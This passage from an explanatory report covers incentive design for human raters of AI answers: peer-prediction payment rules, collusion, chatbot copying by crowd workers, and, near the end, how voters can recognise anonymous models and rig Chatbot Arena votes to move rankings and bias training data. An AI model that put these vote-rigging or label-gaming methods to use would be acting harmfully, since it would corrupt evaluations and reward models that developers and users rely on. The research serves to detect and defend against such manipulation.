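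With four or more raters, the organiser can at least make such plans pay badly. In the four-rater version, when the reports split three to one, the organiser pays the three raters in the majority and gives the dissenter nothing. Nobody is paid for a tie, and each rater earns a tiny amount if all four agree. Honest customers will sometimes split three to one because even good plumbers do some bad work.

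In the plumber example, payments of $15 for a negative report and $6.80 for a positive one would work. Honest customers would earn about $2.06 on average, while customers who always agreed would earn almost nothing. Customers could instead plan for three of them to report "negative" and one "positive", but the one reporting "positive" would earn nothing and could earn slightly more by reporting "negative" too.

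This protection fails if raters share their earnings. The three-to-one plan brings in $45 per plumber, or $11.25 for each of the four. Colleagues who rate together for weeks wouldn't have to exchange money, since they could take turns being the dissenter. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that no payment rule can stop a group that includes every rater and shares its earnings, because the group will choose the reports that pay most. The same applies to one person who runs every account.

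In theory, one honest outsider is enough to change this. If one person runs all the other accounts, the organiser can treat the number of positive reports from those accounts as a forecast of the outsider's report and pay for its accuracy. The person then earns most by reporting honestly from every account. But the payments can be very high, and in simulations they rose exponentially once one person controlled more than half of the accounts.

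Preventing collusion costs less when the colluders are separate raters who can't share money. In the simulations, it added almost no cost when fewer than a third of the raters colluded, but the cost rose steeply above that. If more than half collude, no payment rule can make honesty each colluder's best choice regardless of what the rest of the group does.

All of these rules require the organiser to know certain probabilities, such as how often good plumbers do bad work. A developer rarely knows the equivalent probabilities for a new pair of chatbot answers.

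### Subtracting chance agreement

An organiser who has each rater judge many questions can do without those probabilities. In a scheme that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013, two raters earn a point for agreeing on a question they both judged, minus the agreement that their general habits would produce by chance. The organiser estimates chance agreement from questions that only one of them judged:

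$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[r_1 = r_2] - \sum_s F_1(s)\,F_2(s)$$

The first term is 1 if their reports on the shared question match and 0 otherwise. $F_1(s)$ and $F_2(s)$ are the shares of each rater's other reports that give the answer $s$.

Suppose two raters compare answers labelled A and B. Each answer is better half of the time, and each rater independently identifies the better one 80% of the time. The raters agree on 68% of shared questions, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%.

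| What both raters do | Agreement on shared questions | Chance agreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully and report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always choose A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Judge carefully and report the opposite | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Always choosing A no longer pays, so raters can't rely on the simplest plan. Correlated Agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues proposed in 2016, extends the idea to questions with more than two possible answers. It also counts different answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance, so on a preference scale, "slightly better" and "much better" might count as a match. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) summarises the guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium and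 pays strictly more than any equilibrium in which raters' reports are unrelated to their real opinions of the items.

Two raters who talk can cheat the scheme if they find out which questions they share. They could both choose A on every shared question, and on the rest one could always choose A and the other B. Their chance agreement would then be zero, and they would get a perfect score of 1 without reading anything. An organiser can make this harder by pairing each rater with many others at random and keeping the pairings secret.

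Honest raters can also drift away from the organiser's standard without planning to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models raters who form a finely graded impression of an essay but may report only "high" or "low". Suppose the organiser pays raters simply for matching and sets the bar for "high" slightly above the average essay. A rater whose impression is just above the bar thinks a colleague's impression is probably below it, and so reports "low" to match. That raises the bar in practice, so other borderline raters do the same, and eventually everyone may report "low" for everything. A developer that pays raters for matching labels such as "acceptable" and "harmful" could face the same problem.

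Subtracting chance agreement can stop the drift. But in many of the cases that Frongillo and colleagues analyse, it leaves only one stable bar, and the organiser can't choose where it is.

### Agreed relabelling

If two raters judge carefully but both report the opposite answer, they score 0.18, the same as honest raters. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that if the organiser doesn't know how often each answer should occur, no payment rule can guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than an agreed swap of the labels.

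Their own scheme, the Disagreement Mechanism, comes close to that limit. Raters report their own judgment and a forecast of everyone else's. Each rater can earn more by agreeing with others, but the group earns more when raters with different judgments disagree. Raters who collude tend to agree too much, which lowers everyone's pay. Raters earn as much from honesty as from any relabelling, and strictly more than from any other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy.

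Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination. Their argument is reassuring about raters who only want money, since relabelling would not earn them more. But a group that wants a reward model to learn the wrong preferences could relabel without losing pay.

An organiser who knows how often each answer should occur can sometimes detect a swap. If 75% of customers are normally satisfied, a sudden fall to 25% would look suspicious. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) uses this kind of knowledge to make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium for yes-or-no questions. The method doesn't help with pairs of AI answers in random order, because A should win half the time with or without a swap. The organiser could detect a swap much more easily by including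 a few questions with known answers.

### Spot checks against peer prediction

Choosing the longer answer scores 0.50, far more than careful judgment. Length is a coordination cue that both raters can see at a glance, and subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove its advantage. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this problem affects every peer-prediction rule that doesn't rely on knowing in advance how careful judgments are distributed. Such a rule rewards whatever raters' reports have in common, and the reports alone can't be used to distinguish careful judgment from a shared response to essay length. They prove that, under any such rule, there are situations in which every rater prefers the shortcut to honest effort.

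They propose that a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant in a course, check a random share of the items. Raters earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator on those items and a flat fee on the rest. Careful judgment is worth the effort for each rater, whatever the others do, once the share of checked items reaches

$$p = \frac{c}{y_{\text{careful}} - y_{\text{shortcut}}}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the effort, and the two $y$ terms are the average rewards on a checked item for careful judgment and for the shortcut.

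Suppose a point is worth $1, the evaluator is always right, and length is unrelated to quality. Careful raters match the evaluator 80% of the time, which earns them an average of 30 cents per checked question after subtracting chance agreement, while choosing the longer answer earns nothing on average. If careful reading takes effort worth 3 cents per question, the evaluator has to check at least 10% of the questions for the payment to cover it.

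Suppose the organiser now replaces the flat fee on unchecked questions with the agreement score. Raters who share the shortcut earn 50 cents on each of those questions, and honest raters earn 18 cents. The evaluator would have to check about 56% of the questions before honest raters as a group earned as much as those using the shortcut. It would have to check about 66% to give a single rater a reason to abandon a shortcut that everyone else was using. In this example, peer prediction increases the share of questions that experts must check more than fivefold.

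Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison for all the suitable peer-prediction rules they knew of. A flat fee with spot checks never requires more checking than those rules do to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. They also report that peer grading with spot checks worked well in a large class over three years.

Spot checks also help when raters can talk, because the evaluator can choose which items to check after the ratings are in. Raters then have no planted questions to recognise and warn one another about.

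There are still reasons to use peer prediction. The proof shows that a shortcut can pay better than honesty, but not that raters will find it and trust one another to use it. Newer schemes also try to pay only for agreement that can't be explained by a signal that takes little effort to get, such as a chatbot's answer. And the comparison counts only the work of checking, not the rewards. That suits a course that rewards students with marks, but a developer pays its raters money, and a reward large enough to make rare checks effective might be expensive.

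Working independently of Gao and colleagues, De Alfaro and colleagues combine trusted reports with peer prediction by arranging students in a tree. Trusted reports keep the students at the top honest, and peer prediction extends the incentive to each layer below. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the incentive at the top is strong enough. If an expert checked ten raters and each of them served as the comparison for ten more, one expert could support 110 raters. But each student has to know which layer they are in, and a rater who can talk to the person above can copy that person's report.

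Spot checks suit factual questions better than questions of taste. If a trusted evaluator decides which of two tones is better, raters learn to predict the evaluator's taste to earn the bonus. This is acceptable when the developer wants raters to apply the developer's standards, as in the role Coyne calls extension, but it defeats the purpose of asking what the public prefers.

### What people do when money is at stake

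The first controlled test of whether people settle on honesty under peer prediction gave discouraging results. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to play a Halloween game. Players visited a house, randomly chosen from two types, that gave each of them one sweet in secret. The two types gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had received. A clown then asked each player which sweet they had received and paid them according to everyone's claims.

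Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't chat, but they saw a summary of one another's claims from earlier rounds. Each person received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50. In another 411 games, people played alone for fixed pay.

Under one example payment rule in the paper, honest players earn $0.91 per round, while players who all claim the same sweet earn $1.20 or $1.50. When the rules favoured uninformative claims like this, most players coordinated on them. The researchers also tried versions of Jurca and Faltings's four-player rules, which make unanimity unstable or unprofitable. Players avoided unanimous claims but still weren't honest. With fixed pay, most players were consistently truthful.

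Players therefore coordinated without talking, using only the record of earlier rounds. Developers who use peer prediction would be wise not to show raters each other's past reports, even as totals.

The experiment gives only limited support for fixed pay. Kong and colleagues point out that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, and that nobody encouraged the players to be honest or told them that honesty was an equilibrium. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes work, and fixed pay gives raters no reason to do it. The fixed-pay players also had no partners to coordinate with, so the groups differed in more than how they were paid.

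Other experiments have had better results. In a 2012 survey, John and colleagues asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. Some respondents were rewarded using Bayesian Truth Serum, in which people also predict how others will answer, and they admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. The survey was anonymous, so respondents had less opportunity to learn from one another than the players did. The two studies differ in many other ways, but they fit the idea that peer prediction works better when people can't watch one another.

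### Schemes for preference data

When two AI answers are shown in random order, a rater has no reason before reading them to expect either one to win. A rater who prefers answer A can therefore usually expect others to prefer it too. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), raters rank several items and earn more for each pair they put in the same order as another rater.

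Under the assumptions of *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), an honest report gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as any other report would, provided that the other raters are honest. This is a stronger guarantee than higher average pay, which a cautious rater might give up in return for less risk. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues found that no earlier scheme naturally offered the stronger guarantee without strong assumptions.

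Chen and colleagues also make demanding assumptions. When a rater thinks one of two answers is better, for whatever reason, another rater must be more likely to prefer that answer than the other. This fails if a rater finds an error in a long, confident answer and knows that most other raters will miss it. The scheme's strongest guarantee also requires that raters can't use an outside numbering of the items to coordinate, for example by always ranking item 1 first. Shuffling the items separately for each rater would prevent that, but raters could still rank them by length. The researchers tested the scheme on simulated data and people's sushi preferences, which can't show how paid raters would respond to it.

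*Carrot and Stick* (2024) describes a scheme for raters who each compare only one pair. The organiser scores a rater's choice between A and B using two other raters' judgments of related pairs. If A is better than B, it should also do better than B when each is compared with a third answer. Unlike a simple matching rule, this doesn't require two people to judge the same pair, so the developer can cover more answers for the same money.

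*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) proposes Acyclic Peer Agreement, a scheme designed for the preference data used in RLHF. Its model lets raters choose how much effort to make and whether to report honestly, and it makes the same assumptions about preferences as reward models. The word "acyclic" suggests that no circle of raters earns money by agreeing with one another, which would make the scheme similar to de Alfaro and colleagues' tree.

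The paper defines three properties that a good scheme should have. One appears to rule out equilibria in which raters report without judging the answers. Another is a version of the usual requirement that honest reporting be an equilibrium, and the third concerns the reward for effort. Manyika and colleagues write only that they "hope to prove" that Acyclic Peer Agreement can satisfy all three, so the paper offers a model and a set of goals but does not yet guarantee that the scheme works.

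Even a complete proof would not solve the problem of raters who talk to each other. If Acyclic Peer Agreement bases pay only on raters' reports, Jurca and Faltings's theorem applies to it, so the method cannot make honesty strictly best for raters who already know the reports that will determine their pay.

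## Can raters coordinate without talking to each other?

Raters can coordinate through a shared shortcut even when the organiser hides their names, votes and pairings. The organiser can disrupt some of these shortcuts, but not all, by showing each rater something different.

### Why each rater needs a separate shuffle

Suppose two raters compare answers from models X and Y without knowing which is which. Each model gives the better answer half the time and the longer answer half the time. The organiser pays the raters by Correlated Agreement, which subtracts chance agreement from actual agreement. Chance agreement here is 50%. If careful raters agree on 75% of the pairs, they score 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, while raters who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair and score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

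Raters who always pick the answer on the left can do equally well, depending on how the organiser arranges the screen.

| What both raters do | Score if both see the same order | Score if each sees a separate shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always pick the left answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the organiser shuffles each pair once and shows every rater the same order, each model appears on the left in half of the pairs, so position favours neither overall. But raters can still use position to coordinate: two raters who always pick the left answer vote for the same model on every pair, and the score counts their votes as well-informed agreement. Shuffling separately for each rater prevents this, because the two raters then see opposite orders on half of the pairs and their agreement falls to chance.

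Shuffling the answers separately for each rater also limits the damage to the reward model. Suppose careful raters prefer X's answer to a question 70% of the time, but a fifth of the votes come from people who always pick the answer on the left. Shuffling splits those votes evenly, so X gets 66% of all votes and the gap between the Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. If that fifth always picks the longer answer instead, X gets 76% when its answer is longer (a gap of 1.15) and 56% when it is shorter (a gap of 0.24), so the reward model learns to reward length.

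### Equalising length or allowing for it

An answer's length is the same for every rater, however the answers are shuffled, so the organiser has to remove the difference in length between answers or adjust for it in the scoring.

To remove length as a cue, a developer has to ask the models for answers of equal length or use only pairs that happen to be close in length. The developer then can't learn whether people prefer shorter answers. Raters who want a shortcut may also switch to another visible difference, such as which answer has more headings.

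To account for length, the organiser can sort the questions by which model wrote the longer answer and calculate chance agreement separately in each group. When X's answer is longer, two raters who always pick the longer answer choose X every time. Their actual agreement and their chance agreement are both 100%, so they score zero. Careful raters still score 0.25 if length is unrelated to quality.

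If the longer answer is better 80% of the time, careful raters score only about 0.16, because the correction also removes some agreement that came from real judgment. That is still higher than the zero they would get by always picking the longer answer. But the correction works only for cues the organiser has thought of and measured.

### Formatting, default options and visible votes

| Cue | Can it differ between raters of the same pair? | What the organiser can do |
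|---|---|---|
| Position | Yes | Shuffle separately for each rater |
| Length | Not without changing the answers | Match lengths or allow for length in scoring |
| Formatting | Partly | Show all answers as plain text |
| Default option | Yes | Have no default, or vary it between raters |
| Other raters' votes | Yes | Hide them until everyone has voted |

The evidence that raters influence each other without talking is strongest for visible votes. Planted votes changed later ratings on the news site Muchnik and colleagues studied, and invented scores changed experts' ratings in the grant experiment. Two raters who both copy a running tally would agree every time, and hiding the tally takes almost no effort.

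How to handle formatting depends on whether raters sincerely like neatly formatted answers or choose them to save effort, and researchers can't tell which from votes alone. Showing answers in plain text stops raters from using formatting as a shortcut, but it also removes tables that may have made an answer clearer.

Raters can use a default option as a shortcut even if nobody intended it as one. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, give the example of a task in which only 5% of messages are toxic. Raters who always report "not toxic" agree with each other every time. Honest raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on only 82% of messages, so paying for simple agreement would reward raters who never read the messages. The Correlated Agreement scoring method gives those raters zero and honest raters about 0.06.

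This protection works because the default is the same on every question. If an annotation tool preselects an AI-suggested answer, the default changes from question to question, and raters who always accept it would score as well as raters who choose by length. The organiser could prevent this by removing the suggestion or showing it to only one of the two raters being compared.

### How often do paid raters use chatbots?

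Even if the tool shows no suggestions, raters can ask a chatbot themselves. Zhang and colleagues call such an easily obtained answer a cheap signal.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, show how closely chatbot users' answers can match. In July and August 2025, they gave American crowd workers a short survey about drones that also asked whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people suspected of using a chatbot, 16 named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153, and Alan Turing's name came up six times among the suspected users. Some of the matches may have come from one person with several accounts, because most of the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, where 41% of participants in the main survey had closely related internet addresses.

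Xu and Malkin flagged suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people. They looked for copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI, so they had no independent proof of who had.

Self-reports of AI use vary just as widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study from summer 2024 in which about a third of Prolific respondents said they used chatbots to answer open-ended questions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which only 11% of Prolific workers said they had ever used AI to help with a study. An indirect method that concealed individual answers gave 14%.

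Sehgal and colleagues also observed chatbot use directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of 712,930 tasks those people had submitted on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. An AI model then judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, and it agreed with a human checker on 88 of 100 submissions.

Workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of submissions, although 68% of them had used it at least once. The rate did not detectably rise over the three years. In 40% of the assisted submissions, workers had just one exchange with ChatGPT, which suggests that they often asked about a particular question instead of handing over the whole task.

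The 21 most frequent ChatGPT users of the 408 made 64% of the assisted submissions. Even they seem to have used it on only 5% to 6% of their submissions, judging by how much the overall rate falls when they are excluded.

The 1% may be too low for AI training. About three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect. Workers also got help more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and comparing two long answers can be long and well paid. The 1% could also be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than other workers do. The records cover research tasks in general, so the rate among people who rate AI answers for a living could be quite different.

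### When copying starts to matter

Occasional copying does little harm if raters do it on different questions. Suppose each rater copies a chatbot on a random share $u$ of questions, every copier gets the same answer, and the chatbot is as accurate as the raters. Two raters' errors then have a correlation of only $u^2$, because copying links their errors only when both do it on the same question. If they all copy on the same questions, perhaps because those are the hardest, the correlation is $u$. The effective sample size formula gives the number of independent raters equivalent to a group of five in each case.

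| Share of ratings copied | Copying on random questions | Copying on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 8% | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 84% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Chatbot use at the rate Sehgal and colleagues observed would barely reduce the information in a set of ratings. But if the people Xu and Malkin flagged on Mechanical Turk copied all their answers from chatbots, five raters there would provide little more information than one. A developer therefore needs to know how often its own raters use chatbots, and whether they do so on the same difficult questions.

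### Why ordinary checks miss copied choices

Many common checks look for AI-written text, but a choice between A and B contains no text to inspect. Prolific's optional detector, for example, screens only open-ended questions. Of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues observed, 53% involved a choice, rating or other restricted answer. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were made under instructions that clearly prohibited AI.

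Some researchers have noticed copying in written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI, and 14 of those 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. These figures count researchers who have met the problem, so they don't show how many workers cause it.

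Speed may be a poor clue to AI use. Of the 44 researchers, 28 treated unusually fast work as a warning sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone who pastes text back and forth may save mental effort without saving time.

Simple reading checks may still help. Suspected AI users answered one multiple-choice comprehension question correctly 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the others, although every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried got it right. The researchers suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, a low score identifies inattentive raters but not those who copy every choice from a chatbot.

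Xu and Malkin also tried to discourage AI use. On Prolific, they flagged four of 50 people for AI use in the ordinary survey and none of 50 in a version that asked people not to use AI, a difference that could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of people may still have used AI. Disabling pasting also didn't ensure that people made an effort, as 29% gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

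Because heavy use is so concentrated, Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking workers across many tasks as well as checking individual answers. An employer whose raters stay for weeks is in a good position to do that.

### Scoring agreement beyond the chatbot's opinion

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to spot raters who copy their choices. The organiser asks its own chatbot to judge the questions, sorts them by the chatbot's answer, and calculates chance agreement separately in each group. If $Z$ is the chatbot's answer and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are two raters' reports, then for a choice between two answers the average score is

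$$\sum_k P(Z=k)\left[P(r_1=r_2 \mid Z=k) - \sum_s P(r_1=s \mid Z=k)\,P(r_2=s \mid Z=k)\right]$$

This is the same correction as for length, except that the cue is the chatbot's opinion. Agreement between raters counts only if that opinion can't explain it.

The organiser's chatbot doesn't have to match the raters' answers exactly. Suppose a chatbot's usual choice is the better answer on 80% of the pairs, but each time someone asks, it has a 10% chance of making the opposite choice. Two raters who copy it agree on 82% of the pairs, while careful raters agree on 75%, as before.

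| What both raters do | Ordinary Correlated Agreement | After allowing for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Copy the chatbot | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Under the ordinary rule, copying pays more than reading, so a bonus meant to encourage effort would give raters another reason to use a chatbot. With the correction, reading pays more than copying. Copiers still earn something because the organiser's single answer doesn't perfectly predict the chatbot's usual choice.

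Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees under assumptions of different strength. The stronger guarantee covers almost any way of combining careful reading with a chatbot's answer. It assumes that, once the organiser knows its own chatbot's answer, a rater's chatbot answer reveals almost nothing more about the truth or about other raters' chatbot answers. They tested this assumption with five models, asking each for three separate answers to every question, and it generally failed. After the correction, answers from the same model still resembled each other too much, as in the example.

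The weaker assumption is that, after the correction, careful raters have more in common with each other than copiers have with each other or with careful raters. This held in almost every comparison when the organiser used the same model as the copiers. The exception was GPT-4 on preference data, where copiers had more in common (0.256 on the paper's scale) than human raters did (0.225).

The weaker assumption protects only against what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies. A rater using one works honestly on some questions and copies or guesses on the rest, but doesn't use their own judgment of a question to decide which to do. Zhang and colleagues regard anything more elaborate as unrealistic. But it seems natural for a rater to read both answers and ask a chatbot only when unsure, which is not a naive strategy. The many submissions with a single ChatGPT exchange fit this behaviour,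 though they don't prove it.

### The test on preference data

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts recruited on Prolific. No real cheaters were identified in the data, so the researchers replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a chatbot, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common rating. The test treated all the original raters as honest, although some of them may have used chatbots too.

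They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A perfect method gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. The table also includes expectation-maximisation, a method from 1979 that alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating how reliable each rater is.

| Chatbot that the simulated cheaters copied | Ordinary Correlated Agreement | Expectation-maximisation | After allowing for the chatbot |
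|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The improvement from 0.70 to 0.85 is the paper's best result on these comparisons, and it applies only to GPT-4. With the other four models, the older method did as well or better. A likely reason is that the weaker models' choices differed more from people's, so copiers stood out. GPT-4's choices had more in common with human ratings than two experts' ratings had with each other, which made its copiers hard to spot without the correction.

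The method succeeded with GPT-4 even though the weaker assumption had failed for it. Copiers were a minority in the test, so the method usually compared them with raters who weren't copying. If most raters copied GPT-4, the copiers would outscore the honest raters. If, for example, a copier and an honest rater share 0.10 on the paper's scale, copiers would score higher once they made up about 44% of raters, well above the test's 20% limit.

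All five models are old, and stronger chatbots could make the method better or worse. Raters who copy from them may be even harder to spot by ordinary means, as with GPT-4, and that would make the correction more valuable. But the method uses human judgment as the standard. If a chatbot catches a factual error that two raters both miss, the raters agree with each other against the chatbot and earn credit for a shared mistake. The correction is therefore safer for questions of taste than for factual questions that chatbots answer more accurately than raters do.

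The organiser also has to guess which chatbot the raters use, because the correction often worked poorly when it used a different model from the raters. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a separate score for each likely chatbot and keeping the lowest. They worry less about raters who each use a different model, since those raters should agree less. That may be too optimistic, because errors were strongly correlated among Kohli's AI judges.

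An AUC of 0.85 is also too low to justify dismissing raters automatically. If the scores of honest raters and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches two-thirds of the cheaters also flags about 15% of the honest raters. Among 1,000 raters with 50 cheaters, it would catch about 33 cheaters and wrongly flag about 140 honest raters. The score is better used to choose whose work an expert should check. The test measured only detection, so it doesn't show how real raters would behave if their pay depended on the score.

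### Could shared working conditions align raters' errors?

Raters' errors might also become correlated without any shortcut. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strain makes raters favour soothing and validating answers. They suggest that raters who share an employer, a schedule and distressing material might change in the same direction at the same time.

Raters could experience psychological strain from labeling violent or abusive content in other work, or from comparing answers to prompts about self-harm or abuse. The evidence for this strain comes mostly from content moderation. Public records don't show how often moderators also compare AI answers, or whether strain changes their choices when they do.

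Shuffling the answers and adjusting for a chatbot's opinion would leave this shared bias in place, as would peer blinding. Correlated Agreement could even reward the bias, because strained raters would agree more often about which answer is better. Checking the reward model against a reserved set of human choices wouldn't reveal the problem if the same strained workforce made those choices.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as an untested hypothesis. They describe a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, to check whether they can measure emotional style reliably. If the versions differed, the study would not show that strained raters had caused the difference.

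Their most direct prediction is that raters prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires records of individual raters' choices and assignments, which companies rarely publish. If raters' preferences stayed stable as their exposure grew, after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis would be weaker. A change over time would not prove it, since raters also get tired and may receive different tasks later in the day.

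A randomised experiment could distinguish between these explanations. All raters would judge the same comparisons, half after a block of distressing material and half after an equally long neutral block. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest such controlled studies but warn that they need ethical review because they could harm people who have experienced trauma. In the meantime, a developer could send each pair of answers to raters with different employers and schedules, so that one team's bad week affects only some of the votes.

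## When do coordinated raters get around concealment, and what stops them?

Coordinated raters can get around concealment if they recognise the hidden item, talk outside the platform, choose what they rate, hold several accounts, or prove to a buyer how they voted. Much of the evidence comes from simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by a vote open to anyone. The motive to cheat is probably stronger there than in most paid annotation projects, because a high ranking is good publicity for a developer.

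### How a blind vote works

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site names both models immediately after the vote, and only votes cast before then count towards the ranking.

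Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking. Developers can test unreleased models under codenames, including several versions of one model. Arena shares conversation data from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models.

Anyone who can bias the votes may affect trained models as well as the ranking, because the votes are also used to train models. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, offered developers early access to some of its voting data to help them improve their models. In October 2026, Arena reported training image-generating models on 5 million votes, which raised one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place in Arena's live text-to-image ranking. Critics claimed that using Arena's data could improve a model's performance by 112%, but Arena objected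 that the experiment behind this figure used a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard.

### Recognising a hidden model

A voter who wants one model to win can prepare ways to identify its answers in advance. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested this with 22 models. When asked who they were, models revealed their family or developer more than 90% of the time, but Arena discards votes when a model's name appears in the conversation. A simple statistical classifier using only the words in an answer could distinguish a chosen model from the others with over 95% accuracy for most models, given a suitable prompt. Answer length alone gave 63% to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

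Recognition has probably become easier since then, as Desai and colleagues' results with newer AI models suggest. A developer can recognize its own model even more easily, despite the hidden name, because it can keep a record of everything the model writes.

### How many votes it takes to change a ranking

Huang and colleagues then simulated dishonest voting on top of 1.7 million real votes from the site. They assumed that the voter recognised the target model with 95% accuracy and skipped every battle (Arena's term for a comparison) that did not seem to include it.

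| Change in the simulated ranking | Dishonest votes | Battles needed to cast them |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth place to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Second place to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth place to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Six of the eight one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes, but moving the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125. Casting those votes takes many more battles because Arena chooses the models at random. With 129 models, any one appears in only about 1 battle in 65.

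The vote counts in the table are probably too low, because they seem to leave out votes cast by mistake. A classifier with 95% accuracy also raises false alarms, and the target is absent from most battles. In 1,000 battles, the target would appear in about 16 and the voter would recognise it in about 15. If 5% of the other battles set off a false alarm, the voter would also cast about 49 mistaken votes, yet votes make up less than 2% of the battles in the table. The mistaken votes would help and hurt other models more or less at random, so they would do little for the target, but they would give the site more evidence against the voter.

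Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a dishonest voter who can recognise all the models can help a target model by voting in battles between other models. This works because Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another. If model X has often beaten model Y, a vote that raises Y's score also helps X, because X's past wins now count as wins over a stronger opponent.

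In simulations with 20,000 extra battles and perfect recognition of the models, voting in every battle raised the target model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for voting only when the target appeared. This main result took thousands of votes, although the paper's abstract mentions "hundreds of" votes. The next table shows how the gain shrinks when the voter can't tell which models are competing.

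| Share of battles with unrecognised models | Places gained by focusing on the target | Places gained by voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8 |
| 30% | 4 | 7 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 |

These results are for the best strategy of each kind. Concealment that fails half the time therefore still reduces the damage, but coordinated raters keep more than half of what they would gain by voting in every battle.

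Min and colleagues also ran a smaller simulation with 25 models, in which a trained classifier named the right model for about 79% of answers to unfamiliar prompts. Despite the classifier's errors, voting in every battle raised the target model by an average of three to five places, depending on the method. On real answers from the site, the classifier correctly identified between 22 and 30 of 30 answers from each of three models.

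A gain of several places may reflect only a small difference in scores. In the larger simulation, the targets started at about 92nd place on average, where many models may have similar scores. Arena publishes confidence intervals with its scores, and these may show that two neighbouring models are effectively tied. Both research teams simulated their votes instead of interfering with the site. Several of Arena's developers worked on Huang and colleagues' paper, and at the time they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

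### Recognising test questions

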